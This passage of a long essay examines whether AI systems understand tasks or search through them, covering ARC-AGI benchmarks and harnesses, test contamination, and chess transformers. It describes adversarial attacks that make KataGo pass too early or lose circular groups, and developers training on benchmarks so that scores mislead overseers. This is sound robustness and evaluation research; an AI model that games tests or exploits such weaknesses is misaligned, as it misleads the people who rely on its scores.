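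Models can still struggle with unfamiliar rules. *BabyTheorist* (2026) consists of grid puzzles similar to those of ARC-AGI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working without tools, solved between 51% and 64% of the tasks at the easiest level, where the pass mark was 80%. In one error, it gave a shape the right appearance and moved it in the right direction but by the wrong distance. An examiner can't tell from such an answer whether the model inferred the wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

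*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examined whether small models can use what they know about people's beliefs to predict behaviour. For example, a model may recognise that a shopper who picks up a sealed packet of mouldy biscuits doesn't know about the mould, but still predict that the shopper will complain instead of buying it. Llama 3.1 8B identified mental states correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have been right about 50% of the time, so the model was biased towards the wrong one.

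Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from the model not using a belief it could already identify. Saxena and colleagues warn that an improvement with help doesn't show that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that an error that persists may only mean they chose the wrong kind of help. An overseer also needs to know how a system performs without reminders, since users seldom know which reminder it needs.

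### People's mistakes and machines' mistakes

People fail tests like these too. They misspeak in languages they know well, and a change of wording can confuse a student who understands the material. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that definitions and examples could greatly improve models' explanations without making their classifications more accurate. It compares this gap with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a speaker knows (competence) and what the speaker does on a given occasion (performance). It is unfair to treat a slip as proof that a machine lacks a concept if the same slip wouldn't prove that a person lacks it.

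Mancoridis and colleagues base their reply on which mistakes people make, and give examples of errors they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But they did not test people on their tasks, so readers have to rely on their judgement. Some of the errors are also more like human mistakes than they suggest. For example, a hurried poet may well write a bad rhyme and notice it on rereading.

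Other evidence suggests that models grasp concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of experience that people and 21 language models connect with abstract words. People's answers correlated with each other at about 0.91, but the best models' answers correlated with people's at only about 0.33, and larger models were not reliably closer. An unusual association is not a mistake, so these results don't measure how often models misuse the words. But they do make it risky to assume that models misunderstand things in the same few ways as people.

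That assumption matters even if people and models make the same number of mistakes. A medical exam can leave out questions that any doctor who passed the rest would get right. A model might pass the exam and still fail those questions, so a hospital would have to include them in its own test, along with the tasks it wants the model to do.

### Once developers train on the test

Nwadike and colleagues imagine two models, one that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. If the test questions themselves were in the training data, a model may only need to remember the answers, yet its score would be the same as if it had reasoned or completed a pattern.

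Reddy M and Karmakar looked for signs of such exposure by hiding one of the wrong options in each question and asking models to supply it. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time. That is hard to do without having seen the question, though some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the next number in a series. The paper also reports signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions, but this is weaker evidence because it also counts cases where a model filled in a missing word, which the rest of the sentence often reveals.

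Developers can also train models for consistency. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) proposes training a model so that the answers it produces match the answers it accepts, which is expected to improve accuracy as well. Accuracy may improve, but the model can also reach agreement by learning to accept its mistakes. An overseer therefore learns less from high self-agreement after such training.

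The taxi benchmark has also become a target. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses it to evaluate a different training method. This is legitimate, and training on varied cases can produce a real ability, as it did for the network that learned from random routes. But if a developer trains a network on detours, an overseer can no longer infer from its success with detours how it will handle a change that the training left out, such as a street that becomes one-way.

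Examiners can generate fresh variants from a template so that there is no fixed list to learn, but a model can still learn the pattern those variants share. A stronger response is to change the rules of the task, as researchers do when they give chess programs unfamiliar versions of the game.

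## Whether counting attempts separates search from understanding

When a task is new to a system, an examiner can count how many tries it needs to master the task. A person who works out the mechanism of an unfamiliar lock may open it on the third try, while someone who tries the combinations in order may need thousands. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on this difference. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a skill rather than how much skill it has.

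### Chollet's measure

Chollet's reason is that developers can buy skill. With enough practice games or hand-written rules, a program can become very strong at one game and still be helpless at the next. His measure therefore sets what a system achieves against what it started with. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

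and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is high when the test situations differ a lot from the practice ones. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs, so the formula can guide the design of a test but nobody can calculate it exactly.

The measure rates how a system acquired its skill. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, does badly because it needs a new measurement for every entry. EQUATION gets no credit either, because its programmer supplied the formula. Someone who thinks EQUATION understands falling bodies can accept this rating, since understanding a subject is different from being quick to learn it.

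To put the idea into practice, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, whose grid puzzles CompressARC later attempted. In one example pair, the first grid might contain four grey bars of different heights, and the second the same bars coloured blue, red, green and yellow from tallest to shortest. Another pair repeats the pattern with the bars in different places. The solver then has to colour the grey bars in a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so stored answers are useless. People need about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.

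### Thousands of programs per puzzle

A search can use the example pairs to check whether a candidate rule works. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles. This kind of search soon runs out of time as the combinations get longer.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a language model, GPT-4o, write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He kept those that turned the first grid of every example into the second. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, whereas GPT-4o solved fewer than a tenth when it answered directly. GPT-4o's programs were better than random guesses, because 8,000 random strings of Python would almost certainly contain no working program. But a person wouldn't need 8,000 attempts to colour four bars, and the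 score was based only on the final answers, so it didn't reflect the number of attempts.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, had solved 75.7% of a hidden set of puzzles with six attempts at each and 87.5% with 1,024. Using about 170 times as much computing raised the score by about 12 points, so most of o3's success did not depend on repeated sampling. However, each attempt was a long chain of written reasoning in which the model could propose a rule, test it on the examples and discard it. Chollet suspected that o3 was searching through such chains, but could not confirm this because OpenAI had not published the method.

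More computing did not always help. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best scores on its public leaderboard and in that year's contest rose roughly together, even though the leaderboard allowed about 1,000 times the computing budget.

A developer can also move the attempts from the test to training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a model can invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The model then needs few attempts during the test because it made so many in training. ARC Prize believes this happened, by design or by accident, with both sets of grid puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's standard colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Chollet's formula counts this practice as experience, which lowers the result,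 but a test score doesn't reveal it.

These puzzles no longer separate the leading systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set from 2025, according to ARC Prize's published score table.

### Games without stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games in which an examiner can count every move. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, such as four arrows or a click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim, so the player has to work them out by acting. For example, the player might discover that one shape moves, that a marker rotates it, and that the level ends when it matches another shape. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

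To guard against wins by luck, the designers ran up to a million random moves on each game and required that no level after the first could be won that way. First levels are easier, and in one of them random play wins once in 355 tries.

Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the designers ranked those who finished by the number of actions they took and used a player in the upper middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. If h is that player's number of actions and a is the system's, the score for the level is

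(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. If the person took 20 actions, a system that took 40 scores 25% and one that took 200 scores 1%. On the official test, examiners stop a system at five times the typical human number, where the score would be about 4%. The levels are weighted by their number, so in a game with six levels the last counts six times as much as the first. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%.

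Trying moves blindly therefore lowers the score a lot. But only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning steps and calls to other software don't lower it.

A low count of attempts can also come from a stored record, as it did with LOOK-UP. ARC Prize released a program that replays recorded human games and scores 100% on all 25 public games. The official scores therefore come from 110 games that ARC Prize keeps private, half of them reserved for its contest.

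### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At a preview in 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a network that predicted which actions would change the screen and so avoided wasting moves on the others. Frontier language models did much worse when the full test opened. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, trace the best official score from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. Then the scores rose quickly:

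| Model | Month of release or test, 2026 | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

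ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A system that won by trying random moves in the game could not do this.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. Entries had to run offline, so they could not use the large commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the games contest with 72.56%. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones.

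### What a harness adds

A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness used for Astra preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long.

OpenAI had pointed out this effect in July. Its developers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle open problems in mathematics but could hardly play these games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes turning on the same two functions, preserved reasoning and condensing. Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which, according to the leaderboard, no frontier model had got past the first.

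Chollet responded, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings any customer can use are acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format are not, because the score would then partly measure the person who built them. On this reasoning, the 99.9% is a fair score for Astra, since keeping its earlier reasoning available adds no information about the games.

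### Schema

Some harnesses add much more than memory. In *Schema* (2026), Zeng and colleagues describe one that gets a model to work roughly as a physicist does:

1. The model writes a program that states what the objects on the screen are and how each action changes them.
2. The harness replays every move made so far and reports where the program's predictions were wrong, and the model revises the program.
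3. The model names a goal, and a search routine looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it inside the program.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first result that differs from the prediction.

In one level the player carries a coloured key. The model's program predicted that the key would stay orange, but it turned blue because the player had touched a marker that changes colours. The program accounted for 138 of 139 recorded moves before a revision and all 139 after it. The search routine then examined 2,496 steps inside the program, none of which counted towards the score, and returned a plan of 15 actions.

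Schema scored 99.2% on the public games with Claude Fable 5, an earlier relative of the model in the table, and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The same model scored 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software. ARC Prize does not accept scores on public games as a measure of progress, because a system's designer may have studied the games. But Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema on two other benchmarks. On 21 text games with hidden rules, Schema with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19, while the same model in a basic harness won 11. At maximum effort, the model won 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness.

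The other benchmark is a maze of 256 rooms. In one room the model learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later it met a different ice maze, added the new layout to its program, and found a route of 38 actions that worked exactly as predicted. By about 20,000 actions the program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the system that kept its knowledge in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. On the compression view, the shorter and more accurate record is the better understanding. An ability theorist would put more weight on the second ice maze, where the rule worked in a layout the model had not seen.

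A harness doesn't have to impose this method. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra building compact symbolic models of the games without being told to write programs. It described the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. According to Strands Agents, a software project, a harness that keeps a searchable log of everything that has happened matches the scores of Schema and a similar system while using between a quarter and a sixth as much text. So writing an explicit program may not be the only good way to play these games with few actions.

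### Search that costs no moves

A low action count rules out blind trial in the game, but not search carried out in thought. The Nim program wastes no moves because it does all its searching before it moves. An examiner can see that Schema took 15 actions and 2,496 steps of search, but can see only the actions of a language model that reasons privately.

Zeng and colleagues' tests of Schema's parts show how far the two counts can diverge. On one level, Claude Opus 4.8 began with a program that correctly reproduced all 252 moves recorded so far. Without the search routine, the model had to work out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the full system took 65. Both versions had rules that fitted everything they had seen, so much of the difference came from planning. A low action count can therefore reflect more search.

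A defender of the measure can reply that a system can't search in thought without a model of the game. A player who doesn't know what the controls do can't simulate their effects, and has to learn the rules in few moves to score well. On this view, the count measures how quickly the system learns a usable model, and the planning that follows is secondary. This is largely right for a long game, because a system that plays through a new game in fewer moves than most people must have learned much of how it works.

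But learning the rules can itself be a search. Suppose a program starts with a list of a million sets of rules. It picks each action so that half the remaining sets predict one result and half another, then crosses out the half that was wrong. After 20 actions only one set remains, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The program has checked about two million predictions, but it looks like a very quick learner because it took only 20 actions.

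This works only if the list contains the right rules. ARC Prize tried to prevent anyone from preparing such a list for ARC-AGI-3 by avoiding similarities with existing games and between its own. If stating the rules of a game takes 200 bits, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of that length, far too many to try. A successful system has to propose plausible rules early, so some knowledge must guide its search. ARC Prize assumes that people use basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall. A language model's knowledge may include many games from its training data.

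The comparison with people is also less exact than a single percentage suggests. ARC Prize paid its players a fee for the session and $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions. Pressing a key takes less effort than planning ten moves ahead, so people often press the key to see what happens. The score doesn't penalize a machine for thinking, so a machine has reason to plan more before acting and can use fewer actions than a person who understood the game just as well. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that even matching sequences of moves would not show that a person and a model had learned the same abstractions.

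An overseer may have good reason to count actions anyway. In a hospital, an action could be a treatment given to a patient, and a system that learns from ten patients does less harm than one that needs a thousand, however much reasoning it does internally. The danger is that the system's model of the situation may be wrong. In another test, Zeng and colleagues removed the check that stopped the system when a prediction failed. The system wrongly assumed that it could use a refuelling station twice, continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, and ran out of energy. Over the ten hardest games, removing this check lowered the score from 72.9% to 52.4%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. Whether a system notices a failed prediction may therefore matter more than how few moves it makes when an overseer is deciding whether to trust it in unfamiliar situations.

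### Whether to count computation

If a model can search within its reasoning, where counting attempts would miss it, an obvious remedy is to count the reasoning too. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the cost of each task beside the score, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources. At high reasoning effort, with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the test, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $20 per solved game, including their share of the session fee. People were therefore about 17 times as efficient by price, although Astra needed fewer moves.

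However, price is only a rough measure of computation. It can fall because hardware improves or electricity gets cheaper, without the model understanding the game any better. The harness also affects the cost. With the standard harness, the same model at the same effort cost $40,705 and scored only 54.8%, perhaps because it had to keep repeating reasoning it had already done. More thought per move can also reduce the total cost. In the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort but $26,098 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer moves.

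Even a perfect measure of computation would not clearly separate search from understanding. LOOK-UP uses almost no computation, and the explicit search in Case and Danger's AlexNot also uses very little. A careful person may think for an hour and understand the problem better than one who answers at once. Measuring computation only during the test also leaves out the attempts made in training.

Measuring how computation grows with the size of a problem is more informative than counting attempts. Doubling both heaps in two-heap Nim means a full search must label about four times as many positions, while a player who knows the copying rule still only compares two numbers. An examiner could enlarge a level without changing its principle and record how much text a model writes before it acts. A steep rise would suggest that the model was working through possibilities, and no rise would suggest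 that it was applying a rule. This would be evidence about one model on one kind of problem, not a definition of understanding, since people also calculate and a well-guided search may grow slowly. The test would also not work for problems whose larger versions are harder for everyone, as is usually true of mazes.

### The model or the whole system

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% or 100% depending on its harness, so we need to follow Chen and colleagues' advice and name the system before we can say whether it understands the games. When the harness only preserves the model's reasoning, it is natural to credit the model, just as we credit people for using what they remember. Credit is harder to divide with Schema, where the model wrote the rules and chose the goals, but people wrote the search routines and required every rule to fit the whole record. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier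 models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge. One could equally say that part of the understanding lies in the harness, because it requires the model's rules to fit past data, a check that a good scientist makes without being told to.

An overseer needs to know how much of a system's success comes from the model and how much from its harness when one of them changes. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that Duke University researchers developed on three of the public games. On a version of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. Anyone who saw only the first result would have expected far too much on the second game. Testing the same model with and without its harness, on tasks the harness's designers never saw, shows how much of the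 success will carry over to different software or tasks.

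## Whether skill built on search fails in unfamiliar situations

Researchers can separate what a Go or chess program has learned from the search built around it. They can run the learned part alone, give the search more or less time, and set up positions that rarely arise in real games. In some of these experiments, search lets a program play well in unfamiliar positions. In others, a program that plays far better than any professional loses to a trick that amateurs handle easily.

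### How KataGo combines search with a learned evaluation

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

KataGo, a free program that David Wu created and published in 2019, combines a neural network with search, like the chess programs modelled on AlphaZero. Wu describes the design in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026. For each position, the network gives probabilities for the plausible next moves and an estimate of how likely each player is to win. The search uses both:

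1. Starting from the current position, it follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network estimates the chance of winning from that position.
3. The program adds the estimate to a running average for each move that led there.
4. It starts again from the top, favouring moves with a high average and plausible moves it has rarely tried.

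Each pass is called a visit. Suppose the network at first gives a move a 60% chance of winning, but the search finds a strong reply that lowers the estimate to 20%. As more visits go to that reply, the move's average falls and the search turns to other moves. Search corrected Leela Chess Zero's network in a similar way when it found the queen sacrifice.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search ranked highest and the player who won. The search then starts from better estimates, so it plays better and produces better training data. But this loop corrects the network only on the kinds of positions that come up in its own games.

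### The circular group

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Like any player, the attacker could only place stones or pass, but it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

An earlier attacker had learned to make KataGo pass too soon when KataGo played without search. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained the attacker again.

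The new attacker found a different weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the attacker forms a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones now form a ring with enemy stones inside and outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures the whole ring and usually wins the game.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

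The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. The same player also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without any training against them, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it loses to one of the researchers, a weak amateur. In the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, that researcher estimates that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank among the top 250.

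### Why the network misjudges a ring

In the same discussion, Wu suggests that KataGo's network miscounts liberties. The network used in these experiments is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. It could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties. In a line of stones, the count stops at the end of the line. A ring has no end, so the total may go round again and include the same liberties twice.

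Such an error can reverse a network's prediction when two players race to capture each other's groups. Suppose the ring has five liberties and the stones around it have seven. The players fill in each other's liberties, and the ring runs out first. A network that counted the ring's liberties twice would get ten and predict that the ring wins.

Wu tested part of this idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that the main causes were the convolutional design and a shortage of examples, since he estimated that such rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand.

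If Wu is right, KataGo learned a rule that agrees with the correct one in almost every game. The correct rule counts each empty point next to a group once, which requires keeping track of the points already counted. The faulty rule is simpler to carry out because it doesn't require this. This poses a difficulty for the view that understanding is compression, because training that favors simple rules would do little to replace one that works more than 99.9% of the time.

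### Why more search helps so little

KataGo's search follows the rules of Go exactly, so in principle it could find the mistake by playing on until the ring is captured, but it usually stops much earlier and relies on the network's estimate. Averaging many estimates reduces errors that vary from one position to the next, but not errors that they all share. If the ring is still on the board at the end of 4,000 continuations and the network overrates KataGo's chances in each, the average will also be too high. The network also suggests which moves to try, so the search rarely explores a move that would save the ring if the network rates that move poorly.

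More search does help against another weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo could normally recapture one of them, but the attacker arranges the stones so that the rule against repeating an earlier board position blocks the recapture. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits per move, but was much less successful when KataGo searched more.

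In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer reports that the network's estimates in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. In effect, the network has not learned that the rule matters there. But the search applies the rule to every move, and the damage comes within two or three moves, so a longer search finds it fairly easily. With a ring, the capture can be many more moves away.

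### Three remedies that failed

KataGo's developers began adding examples of circular groups to its training in December 2022. At first 0.08% of its practice games started from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained networks defended well against the original attacker. But when researchers trained the attacker further against these networks, it found other versions of the circular group that worked. A new attacker won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even though KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move.

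Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the 2022 network. In each round KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained until it could win again or used up its computing budget. After the final defence, the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

They also tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. With 32,768 visits per move, it played about as well as top humans and won two of three games against professionals. But an attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Passing totals between neighbouring points therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the shortage of examples may still be part of it.

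| KataGo version | Remedy | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network | Added examples | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | Added examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | Added examples | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | Added examples, including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
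| Retrained 2022 network | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program similar to KataGo | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures for December 2023 come from the version of *Beyond the Board* published by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. The win rates don't fall steadily as KataGo gets more training, partly because researchers trained a new attacker for each version.

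The remedies did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds when KataGo had 512 visits, but only 4% when it had 4,096. The attacker was trained with less than 5% of the computing used for that version. Any particular attack was also easy to block. KataGo struggled to apply what it learned from one ring to others that differed in size or in the stones inside them, although people find these variants about equally easy to handle. This resembles the patchwork that Freeborn expects in neural networks, where fixing one patch leaves the others unchanged.

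Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only faces opponents that play the same way may never have to learn what a ring does. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or letting the program update while others try to exploit it.

### KataGo in 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly because it has seen many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. There are so many combinations of ring size, liberties and neighbouring groups that some will always be missing from the training data.

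In July 2026, KataGo's developers released its first official version that supports transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than the older networks. In late August, they began switching KataGo's self-play to transformers. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional networks, so an overseer should not assume that the new design has removed it.

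Also in July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). The conditions favoured him, as he started with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the second game he chose a long opening sequence to leave KataGo less room to catch up, and won by four and a half points. He was protecting a lead, so the game provides little evidence about circular groups.

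### People have blind spots too

Strong players have always looked for opponents' weaknesses. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* says that anyone preparing to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use any refutation it found. Another commenter imagines training a program against a perfect simulator of Carlsen over millions of queries. The program might well find a way to beat him. We don't know how well the best human players would hold up against such a program, because nobody can test a person this way.

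People can also misjudge rings. One shape, the two-headed dragon, seems to lack the two safe internal spaces, called eyes, that a group normally needs to survive. These spaces are in fact safe because the group loops back on itself. Wu says people often get this wrong at first but usually learn it quickly once someone explains it.

Losing to a specially trained opponent doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding, as the objection says. KataGo's mistakes with circular groups are stronger evidence, because amateurs avoid them and a person can exploit them without a computer. A human player who lost this way would probably be more careful in the next game, but KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so the same trick can work again until someone retrains the network. Every copy of the network also has the same weakness, whereas Carlsen's blind spots belong to one person.

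### A chess network without search

KataGo's failures show that search can fail when it relies on a faulty evaluation. A chess experiment shows how well a network's learned judgement works in unfamiliar positions without a search program, although the network may do some lookahead within its layers.

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on about 528 million positions from online games. Each position was labeled with the best move according to Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move. The network therefore learned to imitate the results of search. It received only the current board and some details such as castling rights, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal move.

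Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They then tested the network on such positions and on others further from ordinary chess. Some came from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, subject to a few restrictions. The strangest boards had two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights.

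| Positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
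| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.73% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network was much better at following the rules than at choosing good moves. On the unfamiliar puzzles, it made four illegal moves in 1,000. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields the king from attack. It handled most other pinned pieces correctly.

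Puzzles are the fairest test of the network's judgement because they usually have only one good move. The network found the best move almost as often in unfamiliar puzzles as in ordinary ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the difference of 2.8 percentage points could be due to chance.

The Chess960 figures are harder to interpret. Many moves are about equally good at the start of a game, so failing to match Stockfish's first choice may not be a mistake. The high figure in the last column is also hard to interpret, because there are few moves to choose from. A player has at most 20 legal moves at the start, and neither the network nor Stockfish chose to move a pawn a single square, which leaves 12. A random choice among those 12 would match Stockfish's first choice about 8% of the time and be among its first ten about 83% of the time. The network did better than chance on both measures,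 but its 22.73% on the first is much stronger evidence of skill than its 88.8% on the second.

On the crowded boards, the network seems to have been no better than chance at picking good moves. A board with nine knights and three rooks may allow around 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would be among Stockfish's top ten about 14% of the time, and the network's moves were among them no more often. It had learned how knights move but not how to play well with so many of them.

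### Why search adapts better to Chess960

The researchers also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it finished third of six, ahead of Stockfish's level 2. In Chess960 it came fifth, behind levels 1 and 2. The usual conversion from ratings to results gives it about two-thirds of the points against level 2 in ordinary chess and about a third in Chess960.

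Mészáros and colleagues' explanation is that Stockfish plays both games the same way, by searching for the best move. It generates the legal moves from whatever position is on the board, so it doesn't need to have seen that position before. Its evaluation function also remains useful, because a rook is still valuable and an exposed king is still in danger. The network has no such procedure and depends on how well patterns from ordinary games carry over.

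Against players on the website Lichess, the network did about as well in Chess960 (rated 1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents were at a similar disadvantage, since they also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. But the researchers could not control who played the network, and Lichess rates players separately in the two games.

The comparison with Stockfish doesn't isolate the effect of search either. Chess960 was new to the network, but Stockfish's developers pay attention to it. The 2026 announcement of Stockfish 18 reported better play in Fischer Random Chess, another name for Chess960. The tournament games also began after full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for each side, which made the positions less unusual.

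### Horde and the wrong goal

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing all the pawns, while White still has to checkmate the black king. Ordinary Stockfish can't play this game. Its search aims at checkmate, and White has no king to checkmate, so searching deeper would not help. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a related program whose developers have added the rules and goals of many chess variants.

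The network had no explicit goal, so it could produce a move for a Horde position as for any other. Nearly 96% of its moves were legal. It came last in the tournament but won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 as Black, according to the paper's table of results. (The paper's text gives 76 for Black, which is the total for both colours.) The network had never trained on a game without a white king, as in Horde, but the habit of capturing pieces helps Black there as it does in ordinary chess.

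The two designs therefore fail differently. Someone has to change Stockfish's goal, but its search can then use the new rules at once. The network plays immediately but badly, and a user who didn't know the game might not notice how weak its moves were.

### Which component to trust

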